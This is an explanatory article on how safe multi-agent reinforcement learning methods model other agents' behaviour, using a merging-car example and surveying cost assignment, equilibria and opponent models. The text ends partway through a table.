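# Modelling other agents' behaviour in safe multi-agent reinforcement learning

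## Why an agent's safety depends on what the others do

Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning (safe MARL) trains several interacting agents, by trial and error, to earn reward while keeping a measured harm under a set limit. The agents may be robots in one warehouse, drones in shared airspace or cars on one road, and the harm is typically something like a collision. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as young, with many open problems, compared with single-agent safe reinforcement learning, which is fairly well studied.

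Safety is harder to ensure with several agents, in large part because whether an action is safe often depends on what another agent does at the same time. For example, pulling out of a side road is safe if the approaching car slows down. An agent that learns to pull out therefore relies on some assumption about the approaching car, even if its designers never wrote it down.

### Reward, policy and critic

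In reinforcement learning an agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent repeats this loop many times and adjusts its behaviour as it goes. Its behaviour at any moment is its policy, a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. Training aims at the total reward over a whole run, with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones:

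J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ is the next, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. E is the average over the randomness in the policy and the environment.

Rewards often arrive late, which makes it hard to know which action produced them. In *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) give the example of chess, where the player gets +1, 0 or −1 at the end of the game, but the last move is unlikely to be solely responsible for the result. One common remedy is to train the policy, called the actor, alongside a critic, a learned function that estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. These estimates give the actor feedback long before the game ends.

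A reward critic can estimate the value V(s) of being in a state, or the value Q(s, a) of taking a particular action there and following the policy afterwards. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. If being at a junction has a value of 10 and going now has a value of 12, going has an advantage of 2, and training makes it more likely.

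### Costs, budgets and several agents

The simplest way to make such an agent careful is to subtract a penalty from its reward for every collision. The trouble, as Kushwaha and colleagues point out, is that somebody has to tune the size of the penalty, and no particular size guarantees that collisions stay below the level anyone had in mind. Safe reinforcement learning therefore usually keeps harm in a separate account. At each step the environment returns a cost as well as a reward, and the designer sets a budget d, the most cost the agent may run up on average. Writing C(π) for the expected total cost, the problem becomes:

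maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Policies that satisfy the inequality are feasible. A second critic, the cost critic, estimates future cost as the reward critic estimates future reward, and many methods combine the two estimates using an adjustable weight on cost, the Lagrange multiplier. The cost is especially easy to interpret if it is 1 when the agent enters a failure state and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then essentially the probability of failure (slightly reduced by the discount factor), and a limit of 0.05 means a failure in at most one run in twenty.

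The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. The agents share a state and, in most versions, act simultaneously. The next state and each agent's reward depend on the joint action, meaning the list of all the agents' actions. A constrained Markov game adds costs and budgets. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the constrained version, which is still in standard use, to work by Eitan Altman and Adam Shwartz in 2000. *SafeDiSTL* (October 2026) uses a form in which the whole team shares one cost and has one budget per episode.

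The definition that much of the field builds on is that of Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*. They consider n agents that share one reward, while each agent i has costs and budgets of its own. With one cost per agent, their problem reads:

maximise J(π₁, …, πₙ) subject to Cᵢ(π₁, …, πₙ) ≤ dᵢ for every agent i

The joint policy is a product policy, meaning that each agent randomises independently. The probability of a joint action is therefore the product of the agents' individual probabilities.

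Agent i's expected cost, Cᵢ, depends on every agent's policy, even though Gu and colleagues let each immediate cost depend only on the state and agent i's own action. This is because the other agents help determine the next state. In their example, a car crosses on a red light. There may be no immediate danger to others, but the disrupted traffic can cause hazards soon afterwards. Kushwaha and colleagues use a more general model in which each cost can depend directly on the joint action, which suits a collision between two cars that move at the same moment.

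In either form, an agent can go from feasible to infeasible without changing its policy, because another agent changed its own. Careful behaviour by each agent also doesn't guarantee safety for all of them. Gu and colleagues give the example of two cars that both decide to cross an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other. Each decision appears safe from the information available to that car, but together they cause a crash.

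### A car joining a main road

A small example makes the dependence exact. A car waits to merge onto a main road as another car approaches. The merging car goes with probability p, and the car on the main road yields with probability q. They collide if the merging car goes and the other does not yield. Since each decides without knowing the other's choice, the probability of a collision is

p(1 − q)

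If a collision has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.05, the merging car must keep p(1 − q) at or below 0.05, so the largest p it may choose depends only on q.

| Probability q that the main-road car yields | Highest p within the budget |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 or more | 1 (always go) |

At q = 0.9 the merging car may go half the time. At q = 0.98 it may always go, because even then the cars collide in only 2% of encounters.

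Now suppose the merging car's model of the other driver puts q at 0.98 when the true figure is 0.9. The car calculates a collision rate of 2%, well within the budget, so it always goes. The actual rate is 10%, twice the budget. The optimisation worked and the constraint was in place, so the excess collisions are due only to the wrong estimate of the other driver's behaviour.

Underestimating how often others yield reduces the car's reward. If the model sets q to 0.9 but the true value is 0.98, the car goes half the time and collides in 1% of encounters. It stays well within budget but unnecessarily gives up half its chances to merge. Because overestimating q reduces safety, a designer who is unsure of its value has to decide how much reward to give up as protection against that error.

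The probability q that another driver yields is also hard to estimate from experience. A driver who yields nine times in ten will yield twenty times in a row about 12% of the time, so such a run is weak evidence that q is 0.98. Different drivers also have different values of q, and an average over all of them can be badly wrong for the one now approaching.

Something close to this happened in California on 14 February 2016, when a self-driving car that Google was testing struck a public bus. In *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street*, Pritchard (2016) described a fender-bender that appeared to be the first accident caused by one of the company's vehicles. Google then made what it called refinements to its software. Business Insider India's *Google's self-driving cars learned an important lesson about driving near buses* (2016) quotes the company's account of the lesson,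 which was that "buses (and other large vehicles) are less likely to yield to us". In the example's terms, Google lowered q for one class of vehicle. Any planner that must guess whether another driver will give way can make the same mistake, however its engineers built it.

### When the other agents are learning too

So far, q has been a fixed number that the merging car might estimate incorrectly. In multi-agent training, q changes because the car on the main road is also learning.

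Reinforcement learning algorithms typically assume a stationary environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same distribution of outcomes. This assumption fails when an agent treats other agents as part of its environment and they update their policies. The same action can then have a different distribution of outcomes, even though the physical environment hasn't changed. Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving target problem. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate it with rock-paper-scissors. If player A always plays rock, player B should always play paper, but this stops being a good strategy once A learns from its losses.

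*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states that an agent's expected return can change when other agents update, even if its own policy and the objective environment stay the same. Standard single-agent algorithms therefore lose their convergence guarantees.

The same reasoning applies to expected cost, where the consequences are worse. Suppose the merging car trains while q is 0.98 and learns to always go. The main-road car then learns that it arrives sooner if it yields slightly less often, and q falls to 0.9. The merging car's collision rate rises from 2% to 10%, even though its own policy has not changed. A cost critic trained on the earlier encounters will keep estimating the rate at about 2% until it has learned from enough new ones. Some of those will be crashes, which are tolerable in a simulator but not on a road. Kushwaha and colleagues list adapting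 to such changes while staying safe throughout as an open problem, and they note that little work exists on it even for a single agent.

### Training together, acting alone

The most common way to train several agents, centralised training with decentralised execution, partly stabilises the learning problem each agent faces. The agents share information during training, then act on their own observations. In *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, Amato (2024) allows the shared information to include almost anything an agent would lack during execution, such as the other agents' policies or the true state of the environment. He interprets the approach broadly and notes that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined it. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) describes it as the dominant way of coordinating agents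 in current transport research and applications.

The shared information is usually given to a centralised critic, which takes every agent's actions as input. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the critics can rely on information the agents will lack during execution, because the critics are not used then. The agents still use their policies during execution, so those must work from local observations.

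In the merging example, a critic that receives only the merging car's action has to learn the expected cost of "go". That cost is 1 − q, the probability that the other car does not yield, so it changes whenever the other car's policy changes. A critic that receives both actions learns a cost of 1 when the merging car goes and the other car does not yield, and 0 in every other case. These costs do not depend on q, so the critic does not have to relearn them when the other car's policy changes.

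But the merging car still has to choose p before it knows what the other car will do. To turn the critic's table into a decision, training must average over the other car's possible actions, weighting them by q. Centralised training supplies an accurate q for the cars that took part in training. That q remains fixed in the policy's parameters on the road, where it may be wrong for a car that behaves differently from those in training.

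This may be a small worry for a fleet that one company trains and deploys together. Amato observes that the arrangement fits most naturally where agents cooperate. The worry is larger on public roads, where a car meets human drivers and vehicles from other manufacturers, none of which trained with it. The transport survey adds that the method needs central infrastructure during training, which may be unavailable where privacy matters or where agents can observe little of each other.

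Centralising execution too would remove the guesswork, since one controller would pick both cars' actions. But this requires constant communication, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each of N agents has ten actions, there are 10ᴺ combinations.

### The complaint against existing methods

Zheng and Gu (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving*, argue that existing safe MARL algorithms "often fail to model other agents". They link this to non-stationarity. In complex environments the other agents' policies change, and an agent that can't model them effectively struggles to learn a good policy or to coordinate. In their own method, one agent acts as a leader and plans for another's response. Their criticism includes the two algorithms in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, which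 Shangding Gu also co-wrote.

In the 2021 paper, the cost value that Gu and colleagues define for agent i averages over the other agents' actions, drawn from their current policies. This assumes that the others will keep behaving as they do now, which in the merging example amounts to using the current value of q. The method has no separate component that predicts the other agents or works out how they would respond if agent i acted differently. The complaint that these methods do not model other agents is accurate if it refers to such a component, but it goes too far if it means that they take no account of other agents at all.

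Maisonhaute and colleagues, who treat modelling other agents as a separate design choice, find that authors tend to present complete algorithms without making clear which parts of the multi-agent problem each component addresses. This can make it hard to check how a published algorithm accounts for other agents' behaviour.

How much an explicit model would help is also an open question. The merging car that collided in 10% of encounters had an explicit model, but the model was wrong. The following sections test Zheng and Gu's criticism by examining what each family of methods assumes about the other agents and how the measured cost changes when that assumption fails.

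## Setting the constraint and deciding which agent answers for it

Before training starts, the designer has to decide what counts as harm and which agent's budget to deduct it from. This is awkward when two cars collide, because it takes both cars' actions to cause the one crash. The designer can count the crash against the agents' budgets in at least three ways.

### Three ways to charge for a collision

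Write aᵢ for agent i's action and a for the joint action. The immediate cost can be

- an own-action cost, cᵢ(s, aᵢ), which depends on the state and on what agent i itself does;
- a joint-action cost, cᵢ(s, a), which depends on what everyone does, although each agent still has its own cost and budget;
- a team cost, c(s, a), which is a single number with a single budget for the whole group.

Own-action costs, the form that Gu and colleagues use, suit offences that an agent commits alone, such as speeding, because the cost is the same whatever other agents do. They suit collisions less well, because a merging car's immediate cost has to be the same whether or not the other car yields. A cost of 1 would penalise every harmless merge, and a cost of 0 would leave a crash unpenalised at that step. The solution is to record the crash in the next state and give both cars a cost for being in that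 state. This works as long as the simulator stores crashes in the state and lets the run continue for at least one more step.

A joint-action cost can represent this conflict directly, since it can be 1 exactly when the merging car goes and the other does not yield. It can also differ between the two parties, which matters if one is a lorry and the other a bicycle. But if both cars receive a cost of 1 for the same crash, the costs don't show which car had right of way. The designer would have to write that rule into the cost function.

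A team cost suits harm that can't be attributed to one agent, such as when three robots push a package and it hits an obstacle, the main example in *SafeDiSTL*. But a team cost doesn't capture how the harm is distributed among individuals. Suppose ten cars share a budget of 0.5 crashes per run. They meet it if each car hits a barrier in 5% of runs, but also if one car hits a barrier in half of all runs and the other nine never do. Separate budgets of 0.05 would rule out the second outcome. A designer can also use both kinds of budget. In *SafeDiSTL*, each robot has budgets for its own obstacle contacts, and the team has a budget for the package.

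### Average limits and limits at every step

The budgets described so far limit the average cost over many runs. Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, object that such a budget does not guarantee safety at any particular moment. Discounting weakens the limit further in long runs. With γ = 0.99, a crash with a cost of 1 at step 100 adds only about 0.37 to the total.

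Their alternative is a function h(s) that measures the safety margin in each state, for example the gap between two cars minus some minimum. The agents must keep h(s) ≥ 0 in every state they visit, so a very safe stretch of driving can't make up for a dangerous one. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) uses an intermediate approach. It limits the mean cost at each step separately, so excess at one step can't be offset at another, but it allows some violations while the agent explores.

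Li and Azizan use "feasible" differently, applying it to states rather than policies. A state is feasible in their sense only if the agents can stay safe from there indefinitely. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 15 metres behind a stationary lorry, and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 25 metres to stop, so it will hit the lorry unless it has room to swerve. Without that room, its state is infeasible even though it has not yet violated the constraint. Control theorists call a set of feasible states a controlled invariant set. Outside it, Li and Azizan's agents stop pursuing reward and try only to reduce the violation.

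To find the set, each agent learns a second policy whose only aim is safety. A safety critic then estimates

V_h(s₀) = min over t of γ_hᵗ⁺¹ h(sₜ)

which is the smallest discounted margin on the path that follows if every agent uses its safety policy from s₀ onwards. If this value is at least zero, the path never breaks the constraint. The algorithm improves the safety policies one agent at a time, holding the others at their latest versions. With five agents and ten actions each, that means comparing 50 options per state instead of 100,000 joint actions. The saving has a price, because the algorithm may overlook states that are safe only if two agents change their behaviour together.

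The safety value also determines what each agent may do while it pursues reward. Given the others' actions, an agent may take any action that leads to a state with V_h ≥ 0. For example, the merging car may wait whether or not the main-road car yields, but it may go only if the main-road car yields.

This rests on a strong assumption about the other agents. A state can count as safe because the main-road car would brake if necessary, but that label is wrong if its driver is looking at a phone. The formal model also has deterministic dynamics, and agents in the exact scheme choose their actions without randomness. If the other driver's choice is uncertain, a strict limit requires the merging car to keep p(1 − q) at zero, so it can never go unless q is exactly 1. With an every-step limit, the designer must therefore either rule out some behaviour by assumption or accept a car that waits forever.

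Li and Azizan tested a neural-network version on three simulated robots, dividing each robot's joints among two to four agents. Over five training runs per setting, it earned much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, the two algorithms from Gu and colleagues' paper. It also generally violated the constraints less, though MAPPO-Lagrangian was about as safe on the simplest robot. The neural version can't list the allowed actions in a continuous space, so it uses a Lagrange multiplier instead, and the convergence proof covers only the exact scheme. The agents were parts of one body and trained together, so the experiments did little to test the assumption that every agent will help to avoid danger.

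### When no agent can gain by an allowed change

Li and Azizan prove that their exact scheme settles at a generalised Nash equilibrium. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. The generalised version requires this only for changes that the constraint allows, and which changes it allows an agent depends on what the others are doing.

Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, give a compact definition for constraints that all players share. Let x be the list of everyone's strategies, x₋ᵢ the strategies of everyone except agent i, and Fᵢ(x₋ᵢ) the strategies that keep agent i within the constraint given the others' choices. Then x is an equilibrium if it satisfies the constraint and

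uᵢ(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(x) for every agent i and every xᵢ′ in Fᵢ(x₋ᵢ)

where uᵢ is agent i's expected reward.

In the merging example, the constraint limits the risk the two cars create together but doesn't determine which of them has to hold back. Suppose the merging car maximises p and the main-road car minimises q, both subject to p(1 − q) ≤ 0.05. At p = 0.5 and q = 0.9 the collision rate is 5%, so the merging car can't raise p and the main-road car can't lower q without breaking the limit. This is an equilibrium, and so is every other pair with p(1 − q) = 0.05. The collision rate is the same at all of them, but the main-road car nearly always gives way at p = 1 and q = 0.95, and never does at p = 0.05 and q = 0.

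Whether an equilibrium exists depends on the shape of the constraint. Rosen's 1965 theorem guarantees one when all players face the same constraint and any mixture of two allowed joint strategies is also allowed. Even the merging example fails the mixture condition, because the collision rate is about 28% halfway between the allowed joint strategies (p = 1, q = 0.95) and (p = 0.05, q = 0). Jordan and Kamgarpour's theorem covers this example. It requires, roughly, that each player's own options form a convex set when the others stay fixed, and that a player at the edge of the allowed region can always move back inside.

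Separate constraints are more troublesome because they can leave a game without an equilibrium. In Jordan and Kamgarpour's counterexample, two players each choose a number between 0 and 1 and prefer it low, but each player's constraint requires the *other's* number to be at least 0.5. The numbers could represent how much care two drivers take. Whenever both constraints hold, either driver would prefer to stop taking care and can do so without breaking their own constraint, so no equilibrium exists. A designer who constrains self-interested agents only on the harm they suffer, and not on the harm they cause, risks creating this situation.

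One agent's violation can also leave another with no allowed action, as when a car pulls out so close that the approaching driver can't stop in time. An earlier existence theorem, which Gérard Debreu proved in 1952 for separate constraints, excludes such cases by assuming that every player always has an allowed response.

Some motion planners compute such equilibria directly. *ALGAMES* (2021) treats every vehicle in a scene as a player and searches for equilibrium trajectories, with a circular collision zone around each vehicle. It is meant to avoid the "frozen robot" problem, in which a planner first predicts the others' paths, then finds no safe path of its own and does not move. *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its solver converged in under 50 milliseconds in tests with an autonomous Renault Zoé at an intersection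 without signals. The method handles two players. With more, the search space grows, and every pair of vehicles needs its own collision constraint.

These planners work out the other driver's part of the equilibrium as well as their own. This assumes the other driver has the objective in the model and treats the same collision limit as binding. Some road users may exploit that limit. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints* (2025) describes a race in which one car can influence a rival's path because the two must not collide. When there are many equilibria, both drivers also have to settle on the same one. If the merging car acts on the equilibrium where it always goes, and the other driver acts on the one where the main-road car never yields, they collide every time.

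### Sharing the blame for one violation

Agents that train together can settle during training which of them gives way, and how the algorithm penalises violations affects the outcome. The simplest rule penalises every agent equally, but *SafeDiSTL* argues that this can teach the wrong behaviour. When three robots push a package towards an obstacle, one of them may need to push sideways while the other two keep pushing forward. An equal penalty discourages all three, including the two that were already acting correctly, and the group can end up deadlocked.

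The method starts from a requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time, such as "always keep the package clear of the obstacles". The cost of an episode is the depth of its worst violation. To spread this cost over time, the method keeps a running maximum and charges only when a violation exceeds every earlier one:

Δcₜ = (worst violation up to step t) − (worst violation before step t)

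If the package comes 1, 3, 2 and then 4 centimetres too close, the charges are 1, 2, 0 and 1. Without discounting, they add up to 4, the worst violation.

Next comes the sensitivity zᵢ,ₜ. This is the size of the change in the episode's worst violation that would follow from a slight change in agent i's action at step t, with all the other recorded actions held fixed. The algorithm obtains it by differentiating a smoothed version of the safety margin through the simulator's equations of motion, so delayed effects count as well as immediate ones. It then turns the sensitivities into shares and charges each of the N agents accordingly:

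wᵢ,ₜ = zᵢ,ₜ / (z₁,ₜ + … + z_N,ₜ)

charge to agent i = N · Δcₜ · wᵢ,ₜ

Suppose the violation has just worsened by 2 centimetres and the three robots' sensitivities are 6, 3 and 1. Their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their assigned costs are 3.6, 1.8 and 0.6, which still average 2. A cost critic learns from each robot's assigned costs and attributes them to that robot's earlier actions. The Lagrange multiplier depends on the undivided cost and rises whenever the team's average episode cost exceeds the budget, so the way the cost is divided cannot make the team appear safer than it is.

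The experiments compare SafeDiSTL with MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and MAPPO, a standard algorithm that trains for reward alone. Within each task, every method was trained with six seeds and the same number of simulation steps. In the transport task, three robots push a package past one to three obstacles. In the navigation task, four agents must stay within communication range as they pass through two gaps. Safe success means reaching the goal without any violations. In the traffic task, six agents meter the flow of vehicles from outer regions into a city centre that must not become too full.

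| Task and measure | MAPPO | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | *SafeDiSTL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, one obstacle: safe success | 8.8% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 35.6% |
| Transport, two obstacles: safe success | 2.5% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 16.2% |
| Transport, three obstacles: safe success | 1.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| Navigation: safe success | 0.8% | 4.4% | 32.8% | 43.9% |
| Traffic: completed trips relative to MAPPO | 100% | 47.6% | 42.5% | 71.4% |

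In traffic, all three constrained methods cut the time above the centre's limit to less than 1% of MAPPO's, so the relevant comparison is how many trips each gave up to do so. The transport results are much better than the baselines', but nearly two-thirds of the episodes still fail even with one obstacle.

Better division of blame does not explain all of SafeDiSTL's improvement over the constrained baselines. SafeDiSTL also uses the running-maximum cost and, at least in transport and navigation, trains one policy network for all the agents instead of one each. The paper's ablations help to separate these effects by keeping equal shares of blame and varying the rest. The best equal-shares variant reaches only 5.6% in one-obstacle transport and 12.0% in navigation, so the division of blame matters a great deal in those tasks. In traffic, however, equal shares with the running-maximum cost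 keep 78.6% of MAPPO's trips, more than the full method's 71.4%, with almost as little time above the limit. The same variant with an ordinary per-step cost keeps 38.8%, though with wide variation between seeds. The gain in traffic therefore seems to come from the form of the cost and not from how blame is divided.

The method also needs gradients through the dynamics, which are hard to obtain when objects make and break contact, though extra simulation can approximate them. More seriously, the sensitivity measures the size of an agent's influence but not its direction. A robot that pulls the package away from the obstacle can receive the same share as one that pushes it towards the obstacle with equal effect. Preserving the total cost also does not make the resulting policy gradient an unbiased estimate of the shared cost's gradient, as the paper acknowledges. The calculation holds the other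 agents' recorded actions fixed, so it leaves out how they would have reacted. If a merging car had pulled out sooner, the other driver would have braked, but the car's share would not reflect this.

Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, divide responsibility by a different principle. In their example, two delivery robots meet at a narrow corridor. Either can yield, but a delay matters more for the one carrying an urgent package. In their method, LiRA, all agents use the same multiplier λ, and agent i bears a share ρᵢ of the penalty, with the shares adding up to 1. The weight on cost in agent i's training is Nλρᵢ, where N is the number of agents. With two robots and λ = 2, equal shares give each a weight of 2, while shares of 0.75 and 0.25 give weights of 3 and 1, so the first robot has more reason to yield.

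LiRA learns the shares by copying the current state of training, running several short continuations under the proposed shares and measuring the total of the agents' original rewards. It uses the results to adjust the shares, then discards the copies. Cao and colleagues prove that, in convex games under further regularity conditions, changing the shares moves the agents smoothly from one generalised Nash equilibrium to another. Costs that were at their budgets stay there, while total reward can change. The merging example has the same freedom, since many pairs of p and q have a collision rate of 5%.

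In all four test tasks, which had between 3 and 400 agents, LiRA had a higher average total reward than either equal shares or a separate multiplier for each agent, by up to 29%. In one task, four cars in a driving simulator shared a limit on the rate of safety events, and LiRA kept within it. LiRA and SafeDiSTL can assign responsibility to different agents. SafeDiSTL assigns it to the agent with the most influence over the violation, whereas LiRA looks for the division that gives the group the most reward, even if the agent that ends up yielding had little to do with the danger.

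Either way, the division holds only among agents that trained under it, which excludes human drivers. Suppose training settles on p = 1 and q = 0.95, which puts nearly all the burden on the main-road car. If the merging car then meets drivers who yield half the time, it crashes in 50% of encounters. A merging car trained to carry the whole burden itself, with p = 0.05, stays within the budget whatever the other driver does, because p(1 − q) can never exceed p, but it turns down 19 of every 20 chances to merge.

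## Choosing how to represent the other agents

With no information about the other driver, a merging car has to keep p at 0.05. To go more often, it needs an estimate of q, and every less cautious method contains one. In some methods, training mixes the estimate into the weights of a neural network, where nobody can isolate it. In others, a separate component outputs a probability for each action another agent might take. The table lists the main choices, roughly from least to most explicit. The last row covers many agents at once.

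| Representation | What the method stores | What it needs at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the environment | Nothing separate | The agent's own observations |
| Average in the cost critic | Expected cost of each of the agent's own actions | The agent's own observations |
| Central critic | Expected cost of each joint action | The agent's own observations (training is over, so the critic has gone) |
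| Learned predictor or latent summary | A network that turns recent history into a forecast or a short vector | Recent history |
| Prediction with uncertainty | A forecast and a range around it | Recent history, often including past forecast errors |
| Types or depths of reasoning | Several driver models and a probability for each | The actions of the driver in question |
| Distribution or graph | The density of agents across states, or a cost function for each linked pair | The current density, or messages between linked agents |

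A designer can also assume outright how another agent behaves, for example that a follower always makes the best response or that an opponent always takes the worst possible action.

### Leaving the other agents implicit

The simplest approach is to run a single-agent algorithm and treat the other agents as part of the environment. Their behaviour affects the costs that follow the learner's actions, and the learner fits its policy and critics to the results.

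Suppose the merging car has gone ten times and the other car yielded nine times. A cost critic fitted to those encounters converges to the average cost of going, 0.1. It would converge to the same value on an icy road where one merge in ten fails regardless of who is approaching. If a new driver arrives, the estimate still holds if the cost came from the ice, but may be useless if it came from the previous driver's behaviour. The critic does not distinguish the two cases.

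Multi-agent algorithms often make the averaging explicit. Write a₋ᵢ for the other agents' actions and π₋ᵢ for the product of their policies. Agent i's expected future cost after taking action aᵢ in state s is

Q_C(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Q_C(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

where the sum runs over everything the others might do. For "go" in the merging example, this gives 1 − q, as before. If the others switch to new policies π′₋ᵢ, the correct average changes by

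Σ [π′₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) − π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s)] Q_C(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

even if each joint action still costs what it did before. The stored average is now out of date by that amount. When q falls from 0.98 to 0.9, the error is 0.08.

Suppose the critic's estimate then moves 1% of the way towards the observed cost after each merge. After n merges the estimate is, on average, 0.10 − 0.08 × 0.99ⁿ, which passes the budget of 0.05 at the 47th merge, after about five collisions. If the estimate moves 10% of the way each time, its average passes the budget at the fifth merge. However, a single crash then raises the estimate from 0.02 to 0.118, more than twice the budget, even if the other driver has not changed.

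Gu and colleagues' algorithms reduce this delay by collecting new experience after each round of policy updates. This helps during training but not on the road, where the car is not retrained after every few encounters.

An average also hides differences between drivers. If half of them yield 98% of the time and the other half 82%, the average q is 0.9 and the car may go half the time. It then collides in 1% of encounters with the first group and 9% with the second. The overall rate is 5%, which satisfies the constraint, but half the drivers face nearly twice that risk.

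The centralised critics described earlier avoid some of this averaging. The best-known early example is MADDPG, which Ryan Lowe and colleagues introduced in 2017. *TransAM* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) points out that the policy in such methods gets knowledge of the other agents only implicitly.

The joint-action costs in the one-step merging example do not depend on q. In a longer encounter they partly do, because the critic estimates

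Q_C(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q_C(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the next joint action. The first term is the immediate cost and doesn't depend on anyone's policy. The second depends on how everybody behaves from the next step onwards. If the main-road car brakes as the merging car pulls out, there is no immediate crash, but whether it runs into the back of the merging car two seconds later depends on its driver's policy. So a central critic also goes out of date, though more slowly in short encounters.

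*SafeDiSTL* uses a current version of this idea. Its cost critic has a central part, which predicts the team's remaining cost from the full state, and a local part, which predicts each robot's assigned cost from that robot's observations. Training penalises any gap between the central prediction and the average of the local ones. This keeps the predictions roughly consistent, but both can still be wrong about a partner absent from training.

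### Predicting behaviour from recent observations

An explicit agent model uses recent observations to forecast the other agents' behaviour, and the policy takes this forecast as an extra input. The policy can therefore respond differently to different drivers without retraining.

With nine yields in the last ten encounters, a simple predictor estimates q at 0.9, and the car may go half the time. This matches the averaging critic's result, but it now applies to one driver and can change quickly. If the driver refuses to yield in the next encounter, and that refusal displaces a yield from the last ten, the estimate drops to 0.8 and the highest permitted p halves to 0.25. A longer memory would make the car's behaviour steadier but slower to adjust to a real change in the driver.

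A car rarely meets the same road user many times, so learned predictors have to work with little evidence. Many of them compress another agent's behaviour into a latent representation, a short vector of numbers with no meaning fixed in advance. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early example called LILI. An encoder network takes the ego agent's states, actions and rewards from the last interaction and outputs a vector z, which represents the other agent's predicted strategy in the next one. A decoder then uses z to reconstruct what happens to the ego agent in that next interaction. The strategies are unlabelled, but because the other agent affects what happens to the ego agent, z can only help the decoder if it captures something about the other agent's behaviour.

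LILI then trains the policy to maximise reward over many interactions, so the ego agent can learn to influence the other agent's next strategy as well as react to it. In air hockey, for example, the opponent aims away from where the ego agent last blocked, and the ego agent learns to steer the opponent's shots towards where it blocks best. Xie and colleagues report that LILI did better than the alternatives in several simulations and on real robot arms.

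Two of LILI's assumptions matter for safety. It assumes that the vector z stays constant throughout an interaction, so z can't represent a driver who starts to yield and then speeds up again. It also assumes that the other agent's strategy is predictable. In multi-agent training, the other agent is normally a reinforcement learner too, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not hold in that case.

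Wallace and colleagues instead update the representation at every step. A transformer (the type of network used in language models) encodes the ego agent's recent rewards, actions and observations as a vector. During training, a second component must reconstruct the other agents' observations and actions from that vector. The ego agent doesn't use this component at run time, so it then needs only its own history. The training data must still include what the other agents observed, which is easy to record in a simulator but much harder to record for human drivers.

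It is also unclear what the vector should predict. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti et al., 2026) compares rock-paper-scissors, where only the opponent's next move matters, with chess, where a player also needs to anticipate later positions. The paper's method, MIX, trains four encoders to predict the opponent's actions, the opponent's observations, future states and the ego agent's future reward. Another network learns how much weight to give each encoder. The paper tests MIX in simplified poker, a predator–prey game, a food-collecting game and a football scenario with six opponents.

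MIX generally matched or beat three methods that each use a fixed kind of prediction. But in the three games with a separate set of unfamiliar opponents, every method tended to do worse against them. An explicit opponent model can also hurt performance against opponents from the training set. In one version of the predator–prey game, where the ego agent could observe only part of the scene, the fixed method that predicts future states did worse against these opponents than having no opponent model.

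These experiments measured only reward, not cost. If a crash affects only the cost, a representation trained to predict reward may discard the details that distinguish the crash from a near miss. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) makes a similar point about learned simulators, whose internal state need not retain information about cost unless they are also trained to predict it.

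Observing an agent also gives only limited information about what it will do next. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tried to forecast the next five moves of agents playing Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. For an agent using MuZero, an algorithm that plans by simulating moves in a learned model, a predictor given only the current state and action got all five moves right 40% of the time. When the predictor was also given the agent's internal plan, this rose to 87%. Cars in one company's fleet could send each other their plans, but they could not get a human driver's plan this way.

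### Attaching a range to the prediction

If a policy receives only the estimate, it responds the same way to 0.9 from ten encounters as to 0.9 from ten thousand, whereas a method that also tracks uncertainty can treat the two differently.

Suppose the car initially treats all values of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After nine yields and one refusal, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives q the probability density 110 q⁹(1 − q). The middle 95% of this distribution runs from 0.59 to 0.98. The car is allowed to go only 12% of the time if q is 0.59 but always if q is 0.98, so ten encounters rule out little of the range of sensible behaviour.

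| How the car uses nine yields in ten | Value of q | Highest p | Chance that the true collision rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
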